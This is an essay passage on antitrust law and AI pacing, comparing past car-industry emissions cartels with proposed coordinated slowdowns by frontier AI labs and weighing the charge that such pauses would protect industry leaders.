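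In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on pollution control by sharing patents, agreeing not to publicise their own devices ahead of the others and agreeing on when to install them.

The most revealing episode was in 1964. California law would make exhaust devices compulsory once the state had approved at least two. The carmakers told the state that they couldn't have theirs ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers soon said they could fit their own to the 1966 models.

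The government argued that an agreement to innovate more slowly restrains trade, just as an agreement to raise prices does. The companies settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. They admitted nothing and paid no fine, but they had to stop any such conspiracy and license their pollution-control patents royalty-free to anyone. States and cities later sued for damages, largely without success. If the allegations were true, the carmakers delayed cleaner cars for years, and it cost them very little.

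### Diesel engines in Europe

The second case ended in much larger penalties. Modern diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by spraying a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue or go further between refills, but it takes up space. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should go between refills, and told each other how much AdBlue their cars would use. Each could then be confident that its rivals' cars would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required.

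In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, without price-fixing or division of markets, and it cut the fines by 20% partly for that reason. It did not object to some of the companies' other joint work, such as a standard AdBlue filler neck.

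In both car cases, the companies agreed to compete less when competition would probably have given the public cleaner air. Supporters of pacing believe that competition in AI is creating danger instead. If they are right, a joint slowdown would protect the public from harm that the companies would otherwise cause. If they are wrong, it would resemble the car cases, because customers would wait longer for better and cheaper models while the companies saved money.

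But even a well-meant AI agreement could repeat the carmakers' offence. If all the labs agree to test each new model for 60 days, a lab that would have tested for 90 days to impress its customers may stop at 60, since it knows nobody else will do more. An agreement should therefore set a minimum and leave every company free to exceed it and to advertise that it has.

California could tell that the carmakers' timetable was wrong because other suppliers had working devices. Similarly, if the leading AI companies jointly announced that a safety method needed another year, the public would need someone independent who could check the claim.

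### What American law lets AI companies agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, meaning that the companies' justification doesn't matter. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

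Alaga and Schuett saw this problem in 2023. Under their proposed scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. Work resumes once the developers have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

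Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the legal risk of the scheme's four versions.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure** | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| **Developers sign a contract with each other** | High, because a court might treat it as illegal per se |
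| **Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor** | In between: one company's failed test still holds back another's product, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| **The law requires developers to pause** | None from obeying the law |

The first version is the safest legally, but it gives a defensive company the least reassurance. In Felstead's view, the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Even a public offer carries some risk, because the FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when the rival ignored it, and "we will slow down if you do" could look like such an invitation.

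A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a professional society that had banned its engineers from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards an AI pause that followed a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. A general speed limit would presumably be harder to defend, since it would apply even when no test had found anything wrong.

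Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit within a week of Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies' leaders agreed to slow down by endorsing the essay, and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the July employee letter as an early sign of coordination.

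The plaintiffs' case looks weak on the public evidence. Courts generally require more than similar behaviour to find a conspiracy, and none of the executives publicly promised a particular speed. Still, companies that made a real agreement would face the same kind of suit. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and the companies could spend years in court even if they won.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. American law generally protects joint lobbying for a law, even when the companies would profit from it, so the cigarette companies could safely ask Congress for a ban.

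Companies can also do a good deal of safety work together. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that they have more room to cooperate than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a project, and a 1993 law gives some protection to joint research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Lawfare suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

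### Why Amodei wants the government involved

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He wanted the government to mediate talks between labs, or at least make them legally possible. The legal difficulty starts when companies agree with each other on how fast to develop AI. Each company can invite in the evaluators he would place there without government help.

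Official guidance would offer only limited help. In 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, welcomed the inquiry partly because of AI. But the agencies can't stop customers or state governments from suing. Congress could do that by law, and some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Even Congress, though, couldn't protect the companies from European competition law.

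The Trump administration was hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Earlier in the year, a White House economic adviser had called it a blessing that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking one another (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026).

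Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought antitrust agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh competition against safety. That seems right to me, and it is a good argument for having someone other than the antitrust agencies decide how fast AI should advance.

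### The charge that pacing protects the leaders

Critics from different political camps think the leading labs want pacing because it would protect them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, and repeated the charge against Amodei's plan in 2026. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, warned in 2023 that AI regulation could create a government-protected cartel. The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of large technology companies, has argued that warnings about all-powerful AI also advertise it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

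Critics can make this charge without thinking Amodei is lying. Karpf agrees with him that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown would benefit the leading labs whatever their motives, because they would keep their lead and spend less on replacing their models. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) adds that a pause might prevent stricter laws, and would give the labs a convenient excuse if progress stalled anyway.

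Safety rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with annual sales of $100 million.

Ferguson's most serious point is about combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. Cartels usually break down because members cheat or new companies enter the market. Regulation could keep newcomers out, an antitrust exemption would let existing companies agree not to compete, and inspectors could catch anyone who cheated. A well-designed slowdown would therefore use many of the same mechanisms as an effective cartel.

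### How good are the replies?

Supporters of pacing can only partly answer the charge of collusion by pointing to outside verification, because verification would help a cartel too. Their answer is stronger if the evaluators also check whether companies are using the extra time to make their models safer, and can tell the public when they aren't. Amodei's plan would do part of this, since evaluators would report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended.

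Another answer is that the government should set the limits instead of the companies. Companies that obeyed a legal limit would not be conspiring, so they would not need an antitrust exemption. Amodei moved toward this position in November, when he proposed legislation. But a slowdown required by law could still serve the industry. The cigarette advertising ban was also a government mandate, and the companies had asked for something very like it. Congress could reduce that risk by setting an end date and requiring evidence of danger to renew the limits.

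The best reply to the charge of collusion is to propose limits that burden the leaders most. Congress could exempt small developers from expensive audits, and it could adopt the waiting period that Amodei proposed, which restrains the leader most. If Anthropic only wanted to keep competitors out, a freeze would suit it better than a waiting period. But a start-up that caught up would lose its exemption and face the same wait, just as it began to threaten the leaders.
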